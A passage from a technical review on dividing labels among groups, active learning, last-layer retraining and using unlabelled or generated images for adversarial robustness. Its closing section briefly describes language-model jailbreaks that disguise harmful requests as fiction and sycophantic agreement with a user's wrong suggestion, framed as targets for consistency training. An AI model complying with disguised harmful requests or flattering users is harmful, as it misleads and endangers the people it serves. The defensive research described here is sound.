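The second term is the number of labels needed to check a predictor. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even a perfect predictor appears to have an error of 25%. Telling whether a predictor's error on one population is 25% or 26% takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. With clean labels, distinguishing 0% from 1% takes on the order of 100. The learner can also check a predictor by learning that population separately, which takes d/ε labels, and the theorem shows that no third method needs substantially fewer.

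With d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 1%, adaptive sampling needs 110,000 labels if they are clean and 1.1 million if they are noisy. Learning every population separately takes 10 million, so noise reduces the saving from a factor of 91 to about nine. The saving disappears if d is below 1/ε, which is 100 here. If the predictor has to come within ε of the best possible error on each population and the learner doesn't know those errors, that adds a term of order k√d/ε, or about 316,000 labels.

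### Sampling the group that may be doing worst

The methods above aim for the best guarantee, but a developer may prefer a simpler rule. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) presents one that builds a training set step by step for a shared classifier that is "minimax fair", meaning that it minimises the largest group error. At each step, the rule samples from the group with the highest plausible error, which is the measured error plus a margin that shrinks as the group's test set grows.

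In the practical version, the margin is a constant divided by the square root of the number of test samples. Suppose the constant is 0.1. A group with 36 errors in 400 test cases has a measured error of 9% and an upper estimate of 9.5%. A group with 2 errors in 25 has a measured error of 8% but an upper estimate of 10%, so the rule samples the second group, whose error is less certain.

The rule also forces some exploration. If any group has fewer than t^ξ training samples after t steps, where the developer sets ξ between 0 and 1, the next sample comes from the group with the fewest. With ξ = 1/2, every group has at least about 20 training samples by step 400. Without a margin or forced exploration, a few lucky test results can make a hard group look easy, and the learner then stops sampling it and doesn't gather the data that would correct the mistake. In simulations with two groups, Shekhar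 and colleagues found that a purely greedy rule often got stuck at the wrong proportions, while their own rule and one that explores at random reached the right ones.

Each step draws two samples from the chosen group, one for training and one for measuring, so half of the samples are used for measurement. With this split, the excess worst-group error falls roughly as 1/√n with the total number of samples n, and provably no rule can improve on this rate in general. However, the bound on this error gets much worse if the ideal mixture contains very little of some group. It is 125 times higher when the smallest ideal share is 1% than when it is 25%.

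The theory also assumes that more data from a group always improves the classifier on that group, and that the errors of all groups can be made equal. Both assumptions fail for a group with an error floor, such as the 8% floor considered earlier for group B. The rule would keep sampling that group long after more samples had stopped helping. Shekhar and colleagues saw this in census data, where extra samples of the worst-served group barely improved its accuracy. They added a term that favours groups whose accuracy is still rising. In a simulation with one group that could not improve, this term left the worst-group accuracy about the same and raised the other group's accuracy by four percentage points.

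### Choosing which examples to label

When only labels are scarce, as with the clinic's unread scans, the learner can use active learning, which means choosing which examples to label. The standard method keeps a set of classifiers that could still be the best and requests labels only for inputs on which they disagree. With one population this is safe, because if all the classifiers make the same prediction for an input, its label can't change their ranking.

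*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that the method can pick the wrong classifier when there are several groups. In the paper's example, two classifiers disagree on half the inputs in each of two groups. On the other half, where they agree, both are always right in group 1 and wrong half the time in group 2.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error where they disagree, group 1 | 25% | 34% |
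| Error where they disagree, group 2 | 33.3% | 0% |
| Total error, group 1 | 12.5% | 17% |
| Total error, group 2 | 41.7% | 25% |

A learner that labels only the points where the classifiers disagree measures a worst-group error of 33.3% for classifier 1 and 34% for classifier 2, so it chooses classifier 1. Over all the data, however, the worst-group error is 41.7% for classifier 1 and 25% for classifier 2. The omitted half, where the classifiers agree, matters because the goal depends on each group's absolute error, and labels from the disagreements show only how the classifiers' errors differ.

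Their solution is to also label some of the inputs on which all the candidates agree, where one estimate per group serves for every candidate. Each estimate takes about 1/ε² labels, like estimating the bias of a coin, regardless of d. The number of labels needed for the disagreements still grew with the product of d and the number of groups.

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, replaced the product with a sum. If the best predictor is nearly perfect, their method needs about θ(d + k) ln(1/ε) labels. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how quickly the region where candidate predictors disagree shrinks as they improve. It is about √d for linear classifiers on data spread evenly over a sphere. With d = 1,000 and k = 100, the formula gives about 160,000 labels at ε = 1%, compared with 110,000 for a learner that chooses populations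 but not examples. At ε = 0.1%, the figures are 240,000 and 1.1 million. Choosing individual examples therefore saves labels mainly when the target error is very low, though the omitted constants make the crossover point uncertain.

Zhang and Zhou prove that if even the best predictor has a worst-group error of ν, any learner that must output a member of the class needs a further kν/ε² labels. For ν = 5% and ε = 1%, that is on the order of 50,000 labels. Like the extra labels in the noisy case, these are needed to measure every population's error accurately.

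### Sources that differ in price and bias

So far, the learner could sample any group at the same price. A hospital or polling firm usually has to recruit from sources that mix groups, and learns each person's group only after paying. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) gives the best allocation for this situation.

In their example, a planner with $1,000 wants to estimate the average body mass index of adults in a state where 25% of adults are physically active and 75% are inactive. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2 and has the same mixture as the state. The planner should maximise the effective sample size, which is

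1 / (q₁²/n₁ + q₂²/n₂),

where q is a group's share of the state's adults and n is the expected number of people sampled from that group.

| Plan | Urban | Rural | Active | Inactive | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest source only | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 346 |
| Matching source only | 0 | 500 | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| Best allocation | 152 | 424 | 228 | 348 | 529 |

The best allocation oversamples active people because they are cheap to find at the urban clinic. The planner corrects for this by averaging within each group and weighting the two averages by the state's proportions. Harding and colleagues prove that for large budgets, no other combination of plan and estimator has a smaller worst-case squared error, even by a constant factor. Here, the advantage over matching the population is only 6%, while sampling from the cheapest source wastes about a third of the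 money.

If the planner cares equally about the accuracy of both group averages, the same rule with equal weights instead gives 600 urban and 200 rural measurements, with 530 active and 270 inactive people. For training a classifier, the upper and lower bounds on the error both shrink as the effective sample size grows, but they differ by a factor that depends on the number and size of the groups, so the allocation may not be the best possible.

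The planner can fix this plan in advance, without rounds, because the prices and the proportions of each group at each source are known, and the theory assumes the same maximum variability in every group. If the proportions are off by 5%, the expected squared error rises by at most about 30%.

### Known groups, samples on demand and combined predictors

All of these methods need a list of groups before collection starts, and they do not protect any group left off it. Most also assume that the developer knows each training sample's group but that the finished model does not receive the user's group as an input. If it does, the developer can use a separate predictor for each group and avoid compromises between them. Shekhar and colleagues note that a user's group may be unknown when the model is in use, or the law may forbid using it.

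Assuming that a developer can draw samples from any group on demand is a stronger assumption. A developer who can only recruit at random has to approach about 100 people to find one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population. An adaptive rule can't avoid this recruiting, but it can keep the developer from paying to label the other 99 people.

When no predictor is perfect, the best sample counts also depend on what the learner may output. The methods from Zhang and colleagues and Haghtalab and colleagues produce a randomised predictor, which picks one of many predictors at random for each case. Zhang and colleagues proved that a learner that must output a single fixed predictor from the class may need about dk/ε² samples. In the running example, it could therefore need 40 million samples, with no saving from adaptive sampling.

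Drawing one predictor at random and keeping it can fail badly on one population. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) describes k predictors, each always wrong on a different one of k populations and always right on the others. Drawing a new predictor for every case gives each population an error of 1/k, or 1% for 100 populations, while keeping a single draw gives one population an error of 100%.

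A majority vote would fix this example, and it works in general when a perfect predictor exists. Larsen and colleagues proved that when none exists, no efficient method can always find a single predictor with nearly the lowest worst-case error, even when the populations are known exactly. The proof relies on a standard assumption about computational complexity. The difficulty arises when the same input has different labels in different populations, as when staff at one company want a newsletter that staff at another treat as junk.

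If each input has the same label probabilities in every population, an efficient method is to pick one of the predictors at random for each possible input and keep that choice permanently. The effects of these random choices average out over many inputs, and the method handles separately any inputs common enough to upset this averaging. It needs about k/ε² additional samples, which adds 40,000 to the 440,000 in the running example.

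## Experiments on dividing training labels among subgroups

The adaptive methods in the previous section have worst-case guarantees, but a developer with one particular dataset often wants something simpler. The standard advice is to collect the same number of labels from every subgroup. Experiments since 2021 show that equal numbers are usually a reasonable choice, that other splits usually work well too, and that for some subgroups the split barely matters.

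### Error curves for real subgroups

In 2021, Rolf and colleagues tested their error curve, σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ, on five datasets with two groups each. They varied each group's share of the training set from none to all, repeated this at other training set sizes, and fitted the curve to each group's errors.

The fitted curves differed greatly between datasets. In one, the model classified small photographs of animals and vehicles by whether the subject travels by air or by land. The fitted τ was almost zero, so photographs of one group barely helped the model on the other. The exponent p was 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, close to the 1/√n curves of groups A and B. In a dataset of book reviews, where the model predicted star ratings, p was only 0.07 for history and 0.02 for fantasy. Doubling the reviews from one genre shrinks that genre's σ² term by 5% at most, whereas doubling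 the total shrinks the shared τ² term by nearly a quarter. The split between groups therefore matters much more for the photographs than for the reviews.

If all groups have the same exponent p, equal numbers of labels minimize average error only when γσ² is the same for every group, so smaller groups would have to be harder, with σ² inversely proportional to γ. If two groups differ only in size, the smaller group's best share of the labels lies between its share of the population and one half. For example, a group with 10% of the users should get about 19% of the labels when p is 1/2. Equal numbers minimize worst-group error only if the groups' curves are identical.

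Over most of the range, moving labels between groups changed the average loss very little but changed the losses of individual groups considerably. A developer can therefore often favor the worse-served group with little effect on average loss, as long as no group is almost absent. For the photographs, average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Giving a scarce group's examples more weight in training helped most at such extremes, but less than a better split did. It made the book-review model worse.

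### Predicting when the split matters

Fitting such curves takes many training runs. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a sign in an existing model that requires less compute to find. For each of several attributes, such as a patient's sex or the type of X-ray image, they divided the data into two groups. They fine-tuned the model on 11 sets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

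The effect of how labels were split among subgroups ranged from none to large. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether it was trained only on them or on none of them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. Extra labels did not consistently help more for groups that were rare in the original data, had poor accuracy or had uneven classes, so the usual explanations did not account for the difference.

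Alloula and colleagues instead explain the effect by how far apart the groups are in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes from an input before its last layer turns them into an answer. They measure this separation among examples with the same correct answer, using total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one region of the representation. It is 0 if the groups overlap completely and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

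They prove that if this distance is at most ε, two last layers trained on different splits can differ in accuracy on either group by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. The last layer receives only the representation, so it can't treat two groups very differently if their representations are similar.

They illustrate this with a network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. The distance between digits above and below five was 0.17, and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share of the training set shrank. The distance between red and green digits was about half as large, and changing how the training set was split between them made almost no difference to accuracy. The theorem doesn't fully explain the second result, because it still allows a change of 17 percentage points at a distance of 0.085. Correlations on the real datasets are better evidence.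 When they trained the whole network, the correlation between a group's separation and its sensitivity to the split was between 0.33 and 0.93.

The distance can help a developer choose which attribute to use when dividing labels among subgroups. In two large pretrained X-ray models, the groups furthest apart differed in imaging view or procedure, not in gender or ethnicity. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or procedure raised mean subgroup accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The method doesn't determine what the split should be, and Alloula and colleagues warn that precise ratios would probably be unreliable.

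### Unequal mixes that match an equal one

Even when the split matters, several splits may be equally good. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with data like the Waterbirds dataset, in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups.

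Their theory gives each picture one feature for the bird and one for the background. Each feature is Gaussian, with its centre at +μ or −μ depending on the kind of bird or background. Its separability, m, is (μ/σ)² for a single number with noise σ, and μᵀΣ⁻¹μ for a list of numbers with noise covariance Σ. A linear classifier puts some weight w on the background relative to the bird, and adds a constant b that favours one class. Its accuracy on a group is

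Φ((m₁ ± w·m₂ ± b) / √(m₁ + w²·m₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution, m₁ is for the bird and m₂ for the background. The first sign is plus if the background matches the bird, and the second is plus for one class and minus for the other.

For each training mix, Pan and colleagues find the w and b that are most accurate on that mix, then calculate the adjusted accuracy, which is the unweighted average over the four groups. When both separabilities are 2, an equal mix gives w = 0 and b = 0, so accuracy is Φ(√2), or 92.1%, on every group. They compare this with a grid of 117,649 mixes. The best tenth have an adjusted accuracy of at least 91.8%, so thousands of unequal mixes come within 0.3 points of the equal one.

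This is because, by the formula, the best classifier ignores the background whenever the two classes are equally common and have the same proportion of water backgrounds, whatever that proportion is.

| Training mix | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Worst-group accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
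| Mostly water | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Background follows bird | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 70.9% | 84.1% |

In theory, a developer who finds land pictures expensive could therefore use the second mix at no loss. But the theory leaves out sample size, because it assumes that training finds exactly the best classifier for the mix. With 1,000 pictures, the second mix has only 50 in each of its small groups, and a real network might not learn those groups well.

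Three numbers describe the mix: the share of one class, and the share of matching backgrounds within each of the two classes. Pan and colleagues calculate how adjusted accuracy changes with each number, move the mix a small step in the direction of fastest improvement, and repeat. To apply the rule to real data, they train one ordinary model, measure its accuracy on each of the four groups, and use those accuracies to solve for the separabilities. This direction often does not point straight toward an equal mix, especially when one class is very rare.

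The experiments tested both directions on two sets of composite pictures (birds and cars), celebrity portraits from CelebA, and online comments from CivilComments. Both rules used the same number of samples. The table gives worst-group accuracy after 15 steps, with the gradient rule first and the balancing rule second.

| Starting mix | Birds | Cars | Portraits | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2% / 79.7% | 57.9% / 50.9% | 80.2% / 69.3% | 59.7% / 54.5% |
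| 2 | 73.2% / 65.8% | 40.8% / 29.9% | 64.0% / 51.8% | 32.3% / 30.1% |
| 3 | 90.5% / 88.4% | 49.3% / 45.9% | 76.9% / 75.5% | 61.6% / 51.4% |

The gradient rule was ahead every time, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. However, Pan and colleagues chose starting mixes for which the theory predicted a clear advantage. They ran each test with three random seeds, and only seven of the 12 differences in adjusted accuracy at this stage were significant at the 5% level. Some of the gaps closed with further steps, so the rule's main benefit is faster progress when the budget is small.

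On the bird pictures, an adaptation of Rolf and colleagues' method reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy from the first starting mix, compared with 84.2% for the gradient rule. The adapted method also required training five models each time it estimated a direction, while the gradient rule needed no further training.

In another test on the bird pictures, the best tenth of 343 mixes reached 95.9% to 96.6% adjusted accuracy, slightly above the equal mix's 95.3%. The Gaussian theory can't explain this, because under that theory no mix can beat the equal one. Real groups may differ in difficulty, as in the curves of Rolf and colleagues, or the top mixes may rank high partly by chance, since so many were tried.

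### Retraining only the last layer

A developer who can't afford a new training set may be able to correct the model with a small one. A network trained on Waterbirds usually learns to recognize both birds and backgrounds, but its last layer relies too heavily on the background. Last-layer retraining leaves the rest of the network unchanged and trains a new last layer on held-out examples. The original version, deep feature reweighting, uses a held-out set with the same number of examples from every group, so the developer needs group labels as well as class labels.

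A group-balanced set can be much smaller than the original training set. In CelebA, where the model has to recognize blond hair, fewer than 1% of the training portraits show blond men. A group-balanced set contains 92 portraits from each of four groups, or 368 in total, compared with about 163,000 for the original training.

Work from 2022 and 2023 cut the number of labels further. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2022), in *Dropout Disagreement*, requested labels only for examples on which a network's answers changed when they switched off random parts of it. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this reached 94% of the original method's performance with no group labels and up to 21 times fewer class labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, then compared several versions on four datasets, with these worst-group accuracies:

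| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, equal classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer retrained, equal classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer adjusted on disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Last layer retrained, equal groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The task in CivilComments is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and in MultiNLI it is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Balancing only the classes achieved, on average, 94% of the accuracy of balancing the groups, but it did much worse on CelebA and MultiNLI, where the groups are most uneven. The version in the third row compares the finished network with a copy saved earlier in training and selects for labeling the examples on which the two disagree most. It needed as few as 20 labels, and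 less than 3% of the held-out class labels. The worst group made up a larger share of the selected examples than of the whole held-out set.

None of the first three methods trained on group labels, but the third method's settings were still chosen using them. In CelebA, this took the group labels of half the validation set, or about 9,900 portraits. LaBonte and colleagues found that 1% of these labels, or about 100, were enough.

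They also found that training on 95% of the data and then retraining the last layer on the other 5%, with classes balanced in both steps, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% compared with training on all the data. This "free lunch", as they called it, required no extra labels. They could not explain the gain, since both parts of the data had the same imbalance between groups.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the gain from retraining comes mainly from better group balance. When they controlled the group proportions, retraining clearly beat ordinary training only if the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. The earlier comparison had also used a weak baseline because it equalized the classes by drawing examples of the rare class more often, which damages ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments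 but does little harm when only the last layer is trained.

The free lunch was therefore largely an artifact, but the method still saves labels. Hill and colleagues found that balancing only the held-out set gave about the same worst-group accuracy as balancing all the training data, so a developer can get group labels for that small set alone. Pan and colleagues later replaced the balanced set with an unbalanced one of the same size, chosen by their gradient rule, and kept the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

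### Choosing individual examples

Many active-learning rules select the inputs that the model is least certain about for labeling. Margin sampling, a common one, picks the inputs with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. It picks a picture that the model rates 48% wolf and 46% dog before one that it rates 90% wolf.

Such rules can fail when the data come from several domains. *Benchmarking Multi-Domain Active Learning on Image Classification* (Li, Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) tested margin sampling on images from different genres, such as photographs, sketches and infographics. Margin sampling was between 0.75 and 2.1 times as label-efficient as random choice, depending on the genres in the pool. It was worse than random choice in three of 12 pools for average accuracy and five of 12 for worst-domain accuracy.

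They also tried first setting the number of labels for each domain, then using margin sampling to choose which examples to label within each domain. The table averages the results over four datasets, including two whose domains are continents.

| Labels per domain | Average accuracy | Mean over domains | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (margin sampling only) | 58.7% | 57.4% | 48.9% |
| Equal | 58.5% | 58.4% | 48.7% |
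| In proportion to error | 58.2% | 58.2% | 49.4% |
| Growing exponentially with loss | 57.9% | 57.9% | 50.5% |
| All to the worst domain | 56.0% | 55.3% | 52.5% |

Giving each domain the same number of labels produced the highest mean accuracy across domains but the lowest accuracy on the worst domain. Giving every label to the worst domain raised its accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points. The exponential rule raised worst-domain accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points, a smaller loss for each point gained.

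Giving most labels to the hardest domain lowers mean accuracy more when training on one domain helps less with the others. In the largest set of genres, infographics were the hardest domain. A model trained on 10,000 infographics classified only 21.5% of new ones correctly, and this training helped little with some other genres. Giving infographics most of the labels lowered mean accuracy across domains by 9 points compared with an equal split. For the continents, where images from one place help more with the others, the loss was 2.5 points. Li and colleagues conclude that no rule was best on every dataset or every measure.

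A model can also be uncertain because the labels themselves are random. Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*, built pools in which 80% of the images had random labels. In the hardest version, the randomly labeled images were ordinary pictures from a single class. The task was to read house numbers, and each rule requested 1,000 labels in each of ten rounds. Random choice led to an accuracy of 53.9%, compared with 38.5% for margin sampling and 30.0% for picking the images on which the model was least confident in its top answer. The two uncertainty rules kept requesting random labels, from which the model could learn nothing.

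A rule that looks for examples unlike those already chosen reached 65.5%. It took few of the noisy images because they resembled each other. The least-confident rule's failure depends on the type of noise, as it beat random choice when the noisy images were plain squares in many colors. Real pools rarely have so much noise, and Khosla and colleagues describe their tests as highly simplified.

Neyman's rule also favors groups whose answers vary a lot. This is right for a survey, because the average of a variable group takes more interviews to measure. A developer training a model, however, has to separate variation that more labels could explain from noise that would remain however many labels were added.

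Another difficulty arises when class frequencies differ between the unlabelled pool and actual use. Suppose 10% of the bird photographs in the pool show puffins and 90% show tanagers, while users' photographs will be 90% puffins and 10% tanagers. The developer can label a random sample and give each puffin a weight of 9 and each tanager a weight of 0.11. This is unbiased, but a few heavily weighted puffins dominate the result. By the formula of Harding and colleagues, 100 such labels have an effective sample size of only 12.

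The alternative is to select more puffins for labeling. But the developer must rely on the model's predictions of which unlabeled photographs show puffins, and wrong predictions bias the sample. In *Active Learning under Label Shift*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021) combine the two methods. They use the predictions to reach an intermediate mix, such as half puffins and half tanagers, then use weights to correct the remaining difference. With that mix, the weights fall to 1.8 and 0.2, and 100 weighted labels give about as much precision as 61 unweighted ones. Relying more on the predictions would reduce the variance further but add bias. In tests on three image datasets, the combination reduced the number of labels active learning needed by up to 60%. It assumes that a puffin looks the same in both places and only the frequencies differ.

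### Costs and groups outside these experiments

Most of these experiments assume that every label costs the same, but Harding and colleagues showed that price differences can change the best plan. The experiments also tend to leave test labels out of the budget. For example, Li and colleagues used a labelled validation set from each domain to decide where the next labels should go.

As with the adaptive methods, the most serious limitation is that someone has to name the groups first. In the version of CivilComments that LaBonte and colleagues used, one attribute records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, including black, Muslim and LGBT. Worst-group accuracy could therefore be about 80% even if accuracy is much lower on toxic comments that mention one particular identity. Alloula and colleagues similarly say of their own results that the balance between finer ethnic groups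 may matter even if the balance between white and non-white patients has no effect.

With a fixed label budget, defining more groups leaves fewer labels for each. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so an equal split of 10,000 labels gives each group fewer than ten. The gradient rule also becomes harder to calculate as the number of groups grows, and Pan and colleagues tested it with at most eight groups.

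Requesting labels for examples on which two models disagree doesn't require a list of groups, so it might also find examples from groups that nobody has named. But LaBonte and colleagues could measure its success only on named groups. Choosing examples without using group names can also lead to the wrong choices. When they chose examples that the model got wrong, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 62.7%, compared with 79.1% when they chose examples on which two models disagreed. This may be because many of the model's mistakes were on examples with noisy labels.

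## Experiments on replacing labels with unlabelled data

The clinic described earlier can afford to label only some of the scans it owns. In 2019, several research groups independently found that unlabelled inputs, like the clinic's remaining scans, can provide much of the benefit of labelled ones in making a model robust to small input changes. Researchers have since extended the idea to computer-generated images and to language models.

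### Why robustness needs inputs more than labels

A robust model has to give the right answer for an input and keep giving it when someone alters the input slightly. Only the first requirement needs a label. To check the second, a developer can take an unlabelled medical scan and search for an allowed alteration that changes the model's answer.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, express this as an inequality:

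robust error ≤ average error + instability,

where instability is the share of inputs for which some allowed alteration changes the model's answer. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had an average error of about 13% and a robust error of about 53%, so its instability was at least 40%. Most of its robust error came from the part that developers can reduce without labels.

### Two methods from 2019

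Both methods combine a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. The first adds a consistency loss, which penalises the model for changing its answer. For each unlabelled input, the developer

1. records the probabilities that the current model gives to each possible answer,
2. searches for the allowed alteration that changes those probabilities most, and
3. adjusts the model so that its probabilities on the altered input move towards the recorded ones.

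The model also trains on the labelled examples, because otherwise it could satisfy the loss by giving every input the same answer.

The second method is self-training with guessed labels. The developer

1. trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples,
2. uses it to guess a label for every unlabelled input, and
3. adversarially trains a new model on both sets, treating the guesses as correct.

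*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) tested both methods, calling them unsupervised adversarial training, and got its best results by combining them. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) called the second method robust self-training. With 500,000 extra images, this method raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.4% to 62.5%, while a consistency loss alone reached 56.5%. Carmon and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so the model's own changing answers make poor targets. The separate model they used to guess labels was right on 96% of test images.

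Neither method works without a thorough search for harmful alterations. When Zhai and colleagues searched in one step instead of seven, robust accuracy with 5,000 labels fell from 33.5% to 0.1%.

### One label in the Gaussian model

Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled sample and about ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for 1% robust error in the Gaussian model. The number of unlabelled samples matches, up to a constant factor, the number of labelled samples that Schmidt and colleagues needed. The learner uses its one labelled sample to guess the other labels, then averages the samples as it would with true labels.

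In the earlier example with 3,072 values per input, a classifier built from one labelled sample had an ordinary error of 0.4%. It has about a 99% chance of guessing the labels of three more samples all correctly. If it does, the average is the same as it would be with four labelled samples, and the robust error is 0.6%. The lower bound on the total number of samples still applies, but nearly all of them can be unlabelled.

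If a share p of the guesses is wrong, the useful part of the average shrinks to 1 − 2p times its original size while the noise stays about the same, so the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many inputs. That is about 1.6 times as many if 10% of the guesses are wrong and nine times as many if a third are.

Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for a learner that uses the unlabelled samples to find the direction in which the data vary most. It needs its one label only to decide which end of that direction is the positive class. But their proof requires the number of unlabelled samples to grow with d instead of √d.

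### The exchange rate between labelled and unlabelled images

In their main experiment, Uesato and colleagues hid most of the labels in two image datasets and measured robust accuracy.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only (4,000 and 1,000) | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Plus unlabelled images (32,000 and 60,000) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| Same images, all with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

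They report that the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images added 21.7 points, over 95% of the gain from the same images with labels. The rounded figures in the table give 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for house numbers. Either way, the images helped nearly as much without labels as with them. But the full label budget was larger than 4,000, because the experiment also set aside 10,000 images from the original training set for validation.

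Carmon and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-10 labels from 2,000 to 32,000 while keeping the total number of images at 550,000. With 8,000 labels, robust accuracy matched that of the best earlier model trained on 50,000 labelled images alone. With 2,000 labels, it was only two percentage points lower.

In the 8,000-label case, 500,000 extra images made up for 42,000 missing labels, or about 12 images per label. This ratio is much higher than one to one, probably because the extra images came from another source and returns diminish. In a separate test, the first 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of all 500,000. Restoring the 42,000 missing labels still raised robust accuracy by about seven points. The experiment also relied on more than 8,000 labels, because the classifier that selected the extra images had trained on all 50,000.

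Zhai and colleagues got much less from unlabelled images. With 10,000 labelled images, adding the other 40,000 without labels raised robust accuracy from 37.5% to 42.5%, compared with 50.0% when all the images had labels. That is 40% of the possible gain, and the share fell to 15% with 5,000 labels. Their method used the current model's guesses in place of labels, and the finished models classified only 60% to 73% of unaltered test images correctly. Whether unlabelled images can replace labelled ones nearly one for one therefore depends on the accuracy of the guesses as well as the number of images.

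### Images from the web

The hidden-label experiments used unusually clean data, because people had already checked that every image showed one of the ten classes. Both papers therefore also used 80 Million Tiny Images, an unfiltered collection of images from web searches.

Uesato and colleagues kept images whose search words matched a class, then ranked them by a classifier's confidence. Adding the top 200,000 to the labelled CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy under a strong attack from 52.6% to 53.4%. Adding 500,000 lowered it to 49.0%, a drop they attribute to a larger share of images outside the ten classes. A much deeper network trained with the 200,000 images reached 56.3%, so most of the improvement required a larger model as well as the extra images.

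Carmon and colleagues trained their selection classifier to recognise an eleventh class, "none of these", and took the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten real classes. These 500,000 images raised robust accuracy to 62.5% and ordinary accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. The two papers used different attacks and training settings, so their accuracies are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a better filter lets a developer use more of a messy pool.

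### Generated images and computing cost

Unlabelled images still improve robustness in recent tests with stronger attacks. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports the following results on CIFAR-10, obtained with one A100 graphics processor. All the models also trained on the 50,000 labelled images.

| Extra images | Robust accuracy | Hours |
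|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 10.7 |
| 500,000 from the web | 58.6% | 28.5 |
| 100,000 of these, chosen at random | 54.2% | 14.3 |
| 100,000 of these, mostly borderline | 57.8% | 14.8 |
| 1 million generated | 58.4% | 61.0 |
| 200,000 generated, aimed at borderline cases | 57.4% | 15.7 |

Predicting the labels adds little time. Training the model that predicts them took about 55 minutes, which the table leaves out. On house numbers, predicted labels gave almost the same results as true ones. Most of the extra time goes to adversarial training on more images, which would take as long if people had labelled them.

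Ghosh and colleagues find borderline images by grouping the images by their internal representations and picking those about equally far from the two nearest group centres. This method clearly beats random choice, but it explains only part of the time saved. When they trained on all 500,000 web images and stopped as early as in the runs with selected images, robust accuracy was 57.6%, almost the same as with selection. Selection helped more with generated images, raising robust accuracy from 55.9% to 57.2%.

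The generated images came from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images. The model was trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so the developer could replace data collection with computation. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that all the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, use generated data, although differences from real images limit its value.

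*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of provably robust networks, reports that the CIFAR-10 model with the highest robust accuracy, 74%, trained on 300 million generated images. Its training took more than 10²¹ operations. Generating the images alone would take one A100 about seven weeks at the speed Ghosh and colleagues measured. The review also reports that doubling the training set of a provably robust network adds about 5% to its guaranteed accuracy.

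*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) used a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal. This consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it complemented the generated images.

### Language models

For a language model, an altered prompt might include a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer, or wrap a harmful request in a fictional story. Models often go along with the user's suggestion (sycophancy) or comply with the disguised request (a jailbreak). If the model responds well to the plain prompt, a developer can train it to give that same response to the altered prompt. This method, called consistency training, closely resembles robust self-training.

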